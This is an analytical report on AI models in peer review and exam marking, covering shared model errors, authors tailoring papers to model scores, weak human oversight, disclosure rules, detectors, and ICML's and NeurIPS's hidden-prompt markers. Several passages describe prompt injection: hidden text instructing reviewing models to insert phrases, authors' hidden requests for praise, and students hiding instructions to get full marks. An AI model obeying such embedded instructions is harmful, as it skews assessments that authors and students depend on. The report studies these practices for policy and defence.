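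Using models from different companies should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. But errors were also more strongly correlated between more accurate models, which institutions would want to use. Hossain and colleagues likewise found the strongest dependence among accurate, leading models, including those from different companies.

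Even a different type of model may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these may not have been errors, since the comparison treated human ratings as correct and the human raters sometimes disagreed. But an institution can't assume that the models are right whenever they all disagree with a person.

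Baumann and colleagues found similar signs in peer review. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how alike the lists were, where 1 is the highest possible score. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and AI reviews 0.882. AI reviews were also more alike across different papers, at 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%.

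That simulation used the same instructions every time, which must have made the AI reviews more alike. Among the real reviews at ICLR 2026, where reviewers presumably used many different models and prompts, the similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a much smaller gap than in the simulation. Similar language also doesn't necessarily mean similar judgement. The scores are more worrying, because in the simulation AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores also predicted acceptance at ICLR better than AI scores did, though the AI scores could in principle reflect something that human reviewers miss.

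Shared errors are hard to notice from the models' answers alone. If three models disagree about a paper, an area chair knows that at least one of them is wrong and can look into it, but nothing prompts the chair to look if they all make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports this limitation in its own method, which looks for contradictions in the models' answers and so misses any error they make consistently.

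Human judges also share biases, as the experiment with a Nobel laureate's name on a finance paper showed. Researchers have always learned what reviewers in their field like to read, so Baumann and colleagues go too far when they argue that gaming one human reviewer doesn't transfer to others. The bigger difference is that authors can test drafts on a model before they submit. For a dollar, Li, Zhang and colleagues did roughly the equivalent of having a future reviewer score 20 versions of an abstract in private and then forget them all, which nobody can ask of a human reviewer.

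### How a known weakness changes what people submit

Once authors know that a model's assessment counts, even honest ones have a reason to tailor their papers to it. A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions can't accept more because everyone's score has risen. If all authors rewrite their papers, they are collectively no better off, but anyone who refuses is at a disadvantage. Rewriting costs a dollar or less per paper, so most authors would probably rather pay than risk being the one who didn't.

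Wealthier groups could still gain an advantage by spending more. When Li, Zhang and colleagues increased the budget for one paper about 17-fold, its score rose by about another point. This is only one paper, but the result makes sense because a larger budget lets an author try more versions and measure each one's score more reliably.

Papers may also become more alike. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the average similarity between different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. This could disadvantage unusual work, especially if its authors have good reasons not to present it in the standard way.

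In schools and universities, students and tutors would adapt to a model grader's preferences. They already study mark schemes closely, which is mostly harmless because a student has to learn some chemistry to satisfy a chemistry mark scheme. Learning to write the kinds of sentence a model prefers teaches much less. Students whose parents can pay for a tutor would probably learn of these preferences first.

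A post on a statistics blog, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), argues that checks built into peer review become "policy levers" rather than neutral diagnostics. Suppose a conference uses a model that scores papers higher if they discuss their limitations at length. In an unannounced pilot, a long discussion could be a useful signal, because careful authors tend to write more about limitations. A year after the conference announces the model, careless authors will be writing long discussions too, and the signal will be much less useful. The pilot would have measured the model's accuracy correctly, but only on papers whose authors had no reason to write for it.

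## Whether a human check catches the model's errors

Nearly every rule that allows models in reviewing or marking keeps a person as the final check. ICLR holds reviewers responsible for what they submit, some universities plan to have an academic sign off the model's marks, and Ofqual forbids using a model as the sole marker. These rules protect authors and students only if the person notices when the model is wrong. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who has tested this on teachers, complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

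### One wrong mark, two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which 8 was fair and 5 was too harsh, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which 2 was fair and 5 was too generous. The researchers also labelled the 5 at random as coming from a human colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

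The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points under the colleague's label and 1.6 under the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. Without this adjustment, the increase is closer to 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the gap was about 1.9 points under the colleague's label and 1.8 under the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

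Teachers corrected generous marks worse than harsh ones, but about equally badly under either label. The estimate of the label's effect on generous marks is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test on both groups together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because it found that the AI label had a significantly larger effect on harsh marks than on generous ones.

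Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI, but the support for this is weak. They asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that teachers gave the AI extra respect. Deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a school shouldn't assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking it.

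A vignette like this isolates the effect of a label well. The work was identical and the teachers could count the correct answers, so the extra deference to the AI can't have come from the difficulty of the marking. The vignette is much less useful for estimating how many errors real examiners would miss. Real scripts come without a list of correct answers, and examiners are often tired or hurried, which could make them rely on the model more. But the teachers may also have been less careful than real examiners, because no student's grade was at stake and the only reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity.

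The experiment also can't show the full effect of seeing a suggested mark, because every teacher saw one. The same team registered a later trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), in which one group sees no suggested mark and another sees one with a reason.

### Why checking is harder than it looks

Anchoring happens when a score a person has already seen pulls their own score towards it. If all the teachers who saw the harsh mark would have given 8 without it, an average gap of 1.4 points would mean that the suggested 5 pulled them 46% of the way towards it, and that the AI label raised this to 53%. Some teachers would have given other marks anyway, so the true pull may be weaker. But most of the gap also appeared when the mark was labelled as a colleague's, so a school probably couldn't solve the problem by hiding that a mark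 came from a model.

Williamson, in the Ofqual working paper, adds that people may be worse at checking a task than at doing it. An examiner who checks a mark only has to decide whether it looks acceptable, and can skip much of the thinking needed to work out what the essay is worth. Williamson notes that this is a particular risk when most of the material is correct, so people may check a better model's work less well. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found this pattern among 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs with algorithmic recommendations. Those who received the better recommendations put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately.

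Asking the model to explain its advice may not help people catch its errors. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals, some of them with AI advice. People who saw the advice were 19 percentage points more likely to side with it, and they relied on it more when it came with written reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, identifies the model as GPT-4, which is now old. The advice may have been good, so siding with it wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection, and the Greek teachers also deferred more to an AI's harsh marks. If this holds in peer review, human reviewers will be least likely to catch the AI's overly harsh judgments, which are the errors that harm authors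 most.

People can also trust a model too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when they weren't. Telling every checker to be more sceptical would therefore make some of them worse. The researchers conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a person or the AI alone than to a person assisted by the AI.

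*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an encouraging counterexample. People checking court files in debt cases were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and spent over 25% less time on each requirement, when they used an assistant that cited its evidence. The requirements were mostly matters of fact, such as the debtor's address or the date of the last payment, so a reviewer could follow the citation and confirm the answer quickly. An exam board could do something similar for a science question by having the model quote the words that earned each mark. Quotations would help less in judging whether a paper is important, because no single passage can settle that.

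A better interface doesn't necessarily make human checks more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people verifying the work of AI agents, a new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

### The model first, then a person

Institutions can combine a model and a person in four main ways. The table shows how much human reading each would need for an exam with 1,000 scripts.

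| Arrangement | Full human readings | What it catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then a person | 1,000 if the check is thorough | Obvious errors by the model | Plausible errors that the checker accepts |
| Person first, then the model | 1,000, plus second looks | Points the person overlooked | Errors the person won't reconsider |
| Both in parallel | 1,000, plus one for each disagreement | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share |
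| Person for doubtful cases only | The flagged scripts | Errors in flagged scripts | Errors the model makes confidently |

In the first arrangement, the model sets a mark and an examiner approves or changes it. The closest evidence on how many errors examiners would miss comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If the model got 60 of the 1,000 scripts badly wrong and examiners caught a third of those errors, they would approve badly wrong marks for the other 40 students.

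Examiners could catch more errors by marking each script afresh, but Williamson objects that the model would then save them no time. Conscientious people may do this anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most participants who were supposed to oversee an AI grader began by trying to grade all the tests themselves. If an examiner and the model disagree, Williamson recommends a second human marker, which adds to the cost.

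Peer review has an extra problem, because several reviewers may see the same model assessment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people rated a conference paper based on one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves little, and people who work from the same critique will tend to agree. But an area chair who saw only the second set of scores would not know that the original reviewers had disagreed about the paper.

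### A person first, then the model

An examiner or reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the model's, then decide whether to revise it. ICLR's 2025 trial of automated advice worked this way and kept each reviewer's first judgement on record. This takes at least as much human time as ordinary marking, so any benefit has to come from better judgements.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's assessments of teaching videos and could revise their own ratings. They clearly disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors. But they revised just 21% of their 312 ratings on items with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions went in the wrong direction, which is about 11 ratings, or under 4% of the 312. An expert who already has an opinion can apparently overlook a model's error without adopting it.

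The same independence makes people slow to accept good advice. Chen and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper. Teaching assistants in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) were more receptive. They formed their own view of a student's work before consulting the AI, and said it caught mistakes they had overlooked. Several preferred an AI that was too critical to one that was too lenient, because they could check a doubtful criticism but might never notice a problem the AI had missed. This preference makes sense for feedback, but the Greek experiment suggests that a harsh AI is also risky for marking.

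The model shouldn't see the person's score, since models can be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave model judges a random low score, presented as the result of a real earlier evaluation, and concludes that prior scores compromise the judges' independence. A model may agree with an examiner's 14 out of 20 only because it has seen that score.

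### Both in parallel

In parallel marking, a third judge looks only at the scripts on which the examiner's and the model's separate marks are far apart. Suppose the model is badly wrong on 60 of 1,000 scripts and the examiner on 100, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on about 6 scripts:

1,000 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 6

If half of those errors go in opposite directions, only about three scripts get the same wrong mark from both. The third judge has to read the other 151 or so scripts with a marking error, which brings the total to about 1,150 human readings. This arrangement requires the most human reading of the four, but it is also the best at exposing errors, including the examiner's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares human and model marks on 70 handwritten exams partly because inconsistencies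 could reveal bias in the instructor's marking.

The calculation depends heavily on the examiner's errors being independent of the model's. If the examiner shares the bias behind half of the model's errors, such as a preference for fluent writing, at least 30 scripts get the same wrong mark from both, and nobody looks at them again. Williamson also wants boards to monitor whether disagreements affect some groups of students more than others, and points out that the third judge must be able to weigh a human mark against a model's. It would be safer for the third judge to mark the script before seeing either mark. A judge who first sees a 9 from the model and a 13 from the examiner may simply settle on 11.

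### A person for doubtful cases only

Only this last arrangement saves a lot of human time. The model marks everything, and people read the scripts that the model or a fixed rule flags as doubtful. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a version of this for high-stakes exams, in which instructors accept the full marks the model awards and concentrate on partly correct or ambiguous answers.

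That rule would catch many answers that the model had marked too harshly, but none to which it had wrongly given full marks. Students could also exploit it by hiding an instruction to award full marks in their answers. If the trick worked, nobody would read the answer and find the instruction.

Another rule is to have a human review the marks of students close to a grade boundary. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's total marks on handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97 with a human grader's but averaged 0.68 marks higher. The study concludes that the AI can't replace the instructor for students near a boundary. With errors that small, checking everyone within two or three marks of a boundary should catch most of the wrong grades.

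A large error can put a student's score far from the boundary. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault affected Massachusetts essays in 2025, including one that received zero out of seven and that a school official re-rated as a six. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* explains that the state sends an essay to a person if the system cannot score it, and that people also check a percentage of the other essays. A good essay that the system confidently gives a zero still counts as scored, so it reaches a person only if it falls in that sample. The fault affected only about one in 500 of the state's 750,000 essays, so there were very few for a routing rule to find.

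Schools can also choose the doubtful cases themselves. In Texas, which also scores most written answers by computer, districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. By July 2025 they had submitted roughly 21,600 reading tests, and scores on 28% of these had risen while the state was still reviewing requests, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The 28% is not the computer's error rate, because schools picked tests they expected to go up and some of the original scores came from people. The rules also don't allow a score to fall, so even random disagreement between two markers shows up as a rise. The results from Dallas are harder to explain this way. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests it submitted, 85% went up, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Whatever the cause, people found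 these discrepancies only because a district requested a rescore, and no district has a reason to request one for a score that is too high.

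## Declaring and detecting the use of a model

If area chairs know that a model drafted a review, they can watch for the errors models usually make. Otherwise they will assume a colleague read the paper and wrote the review. To find out whether a model was used, conferences and journals have asked people to declare it, run detectors on the text, and hidden markers in the papers they send out. Nearly all the evidence comes from research publishing.

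### What a declaration needs to say

A declaration is most useful to the person who will rely on the review, usually the area chair at a conference, and it helps only if they receive it before they use the review. Area chairs use models too, so ICLR's 2026 policy applied the same disclosure rule to meta-reviews as to reviews. Under the policy, reviewers who broke confidentiality by using a model could also have all their own submissions rejected.

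Venues ask for very different amounts of detail.

| Venue | What the reviewer states | What the organisers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | That they followed their assigned policy | Nothing about permitted uses |
| ICLR 2026 | That they used a model | That a model played some part |
| QIP 2027 | The nature and extent of the use | Which tasks the model did |
| ICLR 2027 | Their own first assessment and their exchanges with the model | Which criticisms appeared only after the model's help |

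Asking reviewers only whether they used a model is nearly useless where most people use one for something. At ICML, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy would have had to answer yes, whether they had used a model to correct punctuation or to find the paper's weaknesses. Kim and colleagues could identify the 36.5% who reported a forbidden use only because their survey listed each task separately. A conference could include the same list in its review form, and it would take reviewers about a minute to complete.

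It is also worth asking reviewers which tool they used, so that organisers can check whether the paper was given to a service that trains on users' data. The answer could also help area chairs decide how much weight to give agreement between reviewers. If two reviewers declare the same model and raise the same objection, they may both have taken it from that model.

*Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes one of the most detailed rules so far. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, revised its policy on 29 October 2026. Reviewers must declare using a model to review any part of the work for them, to structure the whole review, to review work outside their expertise, or to produce many reviews quickly. The site then puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of the review, releases the text into the public domain, and leaves the review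 off the reviewer's ORCID record, the online profile where researchers collect credit for their work.

Reviewers need not declare that they occasionally used a model to polish a few sentences. PREreview worries that readers would hold such declarations against people who write in English as a second language, which is a good reason for an exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover reviewers who use a model to clean up or translate the language in all their reviews, and they are quite likely to be the people with the weakest English, whom it was supposed to protect. PREreview says reviewers are welcome to publish in a language they are comfortable writing in, though a preprint's authors may then be unable to read the review.

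### How rarely people declare

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, mentions a journal-level analysis by He and Bu (2025), *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. In that analysis, about 70% of journals had AI policies, yet authors rarely disclosed AI use and AI-assisted writing kept growing. The analysis concerns authors, not reviewers.

In January 2025, He and Bu collected the author policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy at the other 1,529. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared using AI for writing, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimate that in those three months, 40 papers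 showed signs of AI writing for every one that declared it.

The 40-to-1 ratio is rough because it divides an estimate of how much text a model wrote by a count of papers with declarations. Many authors use a model for only part of a paper, so the true number of undeclared users per declaration could be higher. On the other hand, He and Bu may have missed some declarations, because they searched the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals have authors put them in a separate section before the references. Authors who used a model only to fix their grammar may also not have needed to declare it. But even if the search missed nine declarations in ten, the declaration rate since 2023 would be only about 1%.

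A journal's AI policy seems to make little difference to whether authors declare using a model. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with AI policies, which is roughly what you would expect if the policies had no effect, since about 70% of the journals had one. The comparison is loose because He and Bu didn't know when each policy began, and some papers may predate their journal's policy.

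Reviewers may behave differently from authors because few people learn who they are, but there is some reason to doubt that they are more open about using a model. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which over half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own.

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't know the rules or aren't sure which uses count, while others fear that readers will doubt their originality. Kim and colleagues point to another reason for not declaring a model's use, the "AI ghostwriter" effect. In earlier research, people who had a model write for them didn't regard themselves as the text's author, but they also didn't credit the model, as a declaration requires.

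### When concealment pays

Suppose that declaring costs a reviewer 2 units, through lost credit or an area chair's suspicion. Getting caught after hiding it costs 10 units, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected cost of concealment is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so a reviewer who cares only about these costs will keep quiet. In general, concealment pays whenever:

chance of getting caught × penalty < cost of declaring

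Doubling the penalty to 20 would only make the reviewer indifferent between declaring and concealing, and it would double the harm to anyone the institution wrongly accused. Doubling the chance of getting caught would have the same effect on the reviewer, but that requires better detection. Reducing the reviewer's loss from declaring is easier. An institution can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to hold an honest declaration against the person who makes it. If this cuts the loss from 2 to 0.5, declaring becomes the better choice with the same penalty and the same 10% chance of getting caught. Concealing would be better only if that chance fell below 5%.

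A safe harbour matters most under a total ban, where declaring use means admitting a violation. If admitted use carries the same 10-unit penalty as discovered use, concealment lowers the expected penalty whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. This reasoning underlies an argument that Kim and colleagues cite, that prohibition mainly gives people a reason to hide what they do.

A conference that bans models could instead discard a review if the reviewer admits using one, without penalising the reviewer's own papers. But it shouldn't count the discarded review towards a reciprocal reviewer's quota, because people could then meet their quota by having a model write all their reviews and declaring it.

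PREreview partly protects reviewers who declare that they used AI. Sansing says that using AI doesn't necessarily break the site's code of conduct, but failing to declare it does, and that the site wants to be clear about AI use "without being punitive". However, reviewers who declare AI use lose credit for the review, which is one of the few rewards for reviewing a preprint, and future employers can see the public label. PREreview has good reasons for both measures, since readers want to know who wrote a review, but together they may deter many people from declaring.

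### What detectors make of polished reviews

If people won't declare that they used a model, an institution can try to detect it from their writing. Saha and colleagues tested how well five detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, do this for individual reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before anyone could have used a chatbot, and had models produce versions with varying amounts of human input. This gave them 50,156 reviews for the test.

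The two products label text "AI", "mixed" or "human". The table gives the share of each kind of review that they labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection, which uses newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
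| A model wrote it from a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

These are impressive results for telling a model's review from a person's. The other three detectors were free and much worse, and the best of them caught only about 70% of fully generated reviews. But the commercial products sometimes fail to tell a polished review from a generated one, and most assistive-use rules depend on that distinction. They gave about one polished review in 30 the same label as a review that a model had written from scratch, although the reviewer had done only what such a rule allows. Saha and colleagues checked these cases by hand and confirmed that the model hadn't added new technical content.

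A reviewer's risk of being accused despite obeying the rule also depends on which model polished the review. Pangram labelled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. GPTZero's rate for the same Qwen model was 9.2%.

Some reviewers may try to protect themselves with a "humaniser", a tool that paraphrases text so that detectors class it as human. This partly works for reviews generated entirely by a model. In a test on the easier part of the collection, humanising cut the share of generated reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, though Pangram called most of the others mixed. But humanising can make an honest reviewer who used a model only to polish a draft much more likely to be flagged. GPTZero labelled 3.0% of polished reviews "AI" before humanising and 65.6% afterwards.

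Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. A ban is easier to enforce because organisers can also act on "mixed" results. However, Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most people who broke a ban by polishing would go undetected.

### How many accusations would be wrong

A detector's error rate isn't the share of accusations that are wrong. Suppose a conference receives 50,000 reviews, of which models wrote 2%, or 1,000. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 49,000:

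caught: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

wrongly flagged: 49,000 × 0.005 = 245

The detector correctly classifies 99.5% of honest reviews, yet 245 of the 1,145 reviews it flags (21%) are honest. The conference would also miss 100 reviews that models wrote.

Polishing reviews with a model makes this problem worse. If models had polished half of the 49,000 honest reviews, and the detector flagged the polished ones at Pangram's rate of 3.1%, there would be about 760 false accusations, even if it never flagged an unpolished review. Declarations would help, because an area chair could expect a model's wording in a review that the reviewer had declared as polished. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review could also claim to have only polished it, but would have to invent a draft if anyone asked for one.

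The share of accusations that are wrong falls as cheating becomes more common. If models wrote 20% of the reviews instead of 2%, the detector would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 200, so only about 2% of the accusations would be wrong. The process would be more accurate on average, but the people who wrote those 200 reviews would still be falsely accused.

False accusations do not necessarily fall on people at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that a low average error rate can hide a reviewer who naturally writes the way models do, and whom a style-based test will flag every time. An error rate of 0.5% could mean that every reviewer has a small chance of being wrongly flagged, or that one reviewer in 200 always is. In the second case, five flagged reviews from the same person are hardly better evidence of model use than one.

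Human suspicion has the same weakness, but no measured error rate. For *Beyond Detection* (2026), Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had chaired or helped to run AI and human-computer interaction conferences. One said they had been told to make sure that other reviewers' reviews weren't AI-generated, on top of their existing work. The researchers also analysed 448 social media posts about AI in peer review. In 12.3% of them, people discussed detection and policing. Some called for strict sanctions, and others warned about false positives and damaged reputations. In 27.5%, people called for procedural safeguards such as disclosure rules and oversight. The posts came from keyword searches, so they show what people argue about but not how common each view is.

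### A detector behind 178 rejections

NeurIPS has gone further than most conferences in acting on a detector's results, though against authors instead of reviewers. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, required authors to write their papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs ran the detector Pangram on the submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%), and asked for proof of compliance for another 123.

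Pangram divides a paper into passages, classifies each one separately, and scores the paper by the share classified as AI-generated. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a little generated text could cause a whole long passage to be classified as AI-generated, so they tried passages of about 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 100% fell to 2.2%.

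| Score | Other condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The 123 had to supply a version history, identify a draft from before they used AI, and show that the AI's edits had added nothing of substance. The 178 had no ordinary right of appeal.

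These rejections rest on better evidence than a flag on a single review would. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more. Saha and colleagues note that most reviews fit into one of Pangram's passages, so their 3% error rate for polished text applies to a passage, not a whole paper. If errors on different passages were independent, an honestly polished paper would almost never have half its passages flagged. But they may not be, because one author's style runs through the whole paper, and the experiment by Saha and colleagues can't show whether they are.

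To test whether Pangram flags polished text, the chairs had a model edit ten short passages in various permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, a test of ten passages would still produce no false alarms about three times in four, so this result is compatible with those of Saha and colleagues.

As the third row of the table shows, a paper that scored between 50% and 80% was safe under the published thresholds if its authors had admitted to using AI, but not if they had denied it or left it out. This rewards honesty about using AI, but unfortunately it also means that innocent authors who truthfully say they used none face the lowest threshold for conviction.

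### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML used hidden text in papers, rather than detectors, to enforce its ban on reviewers using language models. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000, and the hidden text instructed any model that read it to include both in the review. Software searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

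Drawing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers in a way that a detector can't. A reviewer may well write one of the phrases by chance, but the draw doesn't depend on how that person writes. Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, stress that this limits false matches without any assumption about human reviews. A reviewer who favours stock phrases is also unlikely to be accused repeatedly, because each paper has its own draw.

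A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose that an honest review happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. Those eight make 28 pairs, so the chance that the review contains the pair drawn for its paper is 28 in 14.4 billion. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were like this, the chance of even one false match among them would be:

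53,000 × 28 / 14,400,000,000 ≈ 0.0001

That is 1 in 10,000, which matches ICML's figure for the chance of incorrectly flagging even a single review. The eight phrases are only an illustration, but they show how the risk can stay tiny even though people often use common phrases. If the same 53,000 reviews were all honest, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would flag about 265 of them on average.

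ICML found matches in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. It also rejected 497 papers submitted by reciprocal reviewers who had broken the ban. ICML had warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that they could lose their own submissions for breaking the ban.

Different accounts of these numbers circulate because the organisers corrected their announcement. In the original ICML post of 18 March 2026, they attributed the 497 rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. On 26 March, they clarified that only 398 of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers of active submissions, and that the 497 papers belonged to them. The other 108 had no such paper that could be rejected. The numbers of flagged reviews, flagged reviewers and rejected papers did not change. The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews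 and 1.5% of those under the ban, so both percentages are correct.

Markers miss a great deal of model use, since anyone can remove the phrases or rewrite the model's text. The 506 reviewers who were caught made up 4.6% of the approximately 10,900 working under the ban. If between a quarter and a half of those reviewers used a model, as the survey and the detector roughly suggest, ICML caught between 9% and 18% of the users. The penalty would then have to be five to eleven times as bad for a reviewer as declaring to make concealment the worse choice on average. Many reviewers apparently didn't consider the odds of being caught at all, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and 506 people still pasted in the phrases.

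Markers may also eventually stop working. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But an organiser's marker works in the same way as an author's hidden request for praise, so if developers teach models to ignore one, the models will probably ignore the other. Model reviews would then be harder to manipulate, but conferences would lose their best evidence of model use.

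### The objection about trust

NeurIPS adopted hidden markers for its 2026 conference to enforce its ban on sharing submissions with models it hasn't approved. The markers suit this rule well because the offence is giving the paper to the model, whatever the reviewer does with the answer. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers were unhappy. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" on which reviewing depends. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, argued that markers don't solve the larger problems of peer review and that reviewers get too much of the blame.

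Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that the method is workable and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in generated text. Shah helped to develop the method and ran it at ICML, so his account of researchers' opinions isn't neutral. But there are good reasons to use markers whether or not they are popular. ICML had promised some authors that no reviewer would use a model on their papers, and those authors had reason to expect the conference to check. Markers are also less intrusive than detectors, since honest reviewers don't have to worry about how their prose sounds.

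Reviewers who find the hidden instructions may also blame the paper's authors for them. Auer converts some papers to Word files, which made the instructions visible, and he rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted them. He withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who never wrote could have got an innocent author's submission rejected. A conference could prevent this by telling all reviewers beforehand that it may add hidden text and asking them to report any they find. This would catch fewer people, though ICML's experience suggests it would still catch many.

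The markers may also produce false positives. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and one of the phrases that The Transmitter reports is "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in every paper, ICML's figure of 1 in 10,000 would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw from a very large dictionary. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the markers less effective. ICML published its method and error rate after acting on the results, and NeurIPS could do the same.

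### From suspicion to penalty

A detector's result can justify questioning a reviewer, but not punishing one. The same is true of an area chair's hunch, or of someone publishing several long reviews with the same structure in a short time, which PREreview gives as grounds for an investigation. Saha and colleagues report that ICLR used detection tools in this way in 2026, to decide which reviews its area chairs should examine.

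The area chair can then seek better evidence than style by asking the reviewer to explain one of the criticisms, or to share notes and early drafts. Someone who read the paper should be able to defend an objection to it even if a model rewrote the sentence. Missing drafts prove little, since many people type straight into the form. A second detector's agreement also proves little if both detectors react to the same features of the reviewer's writing.

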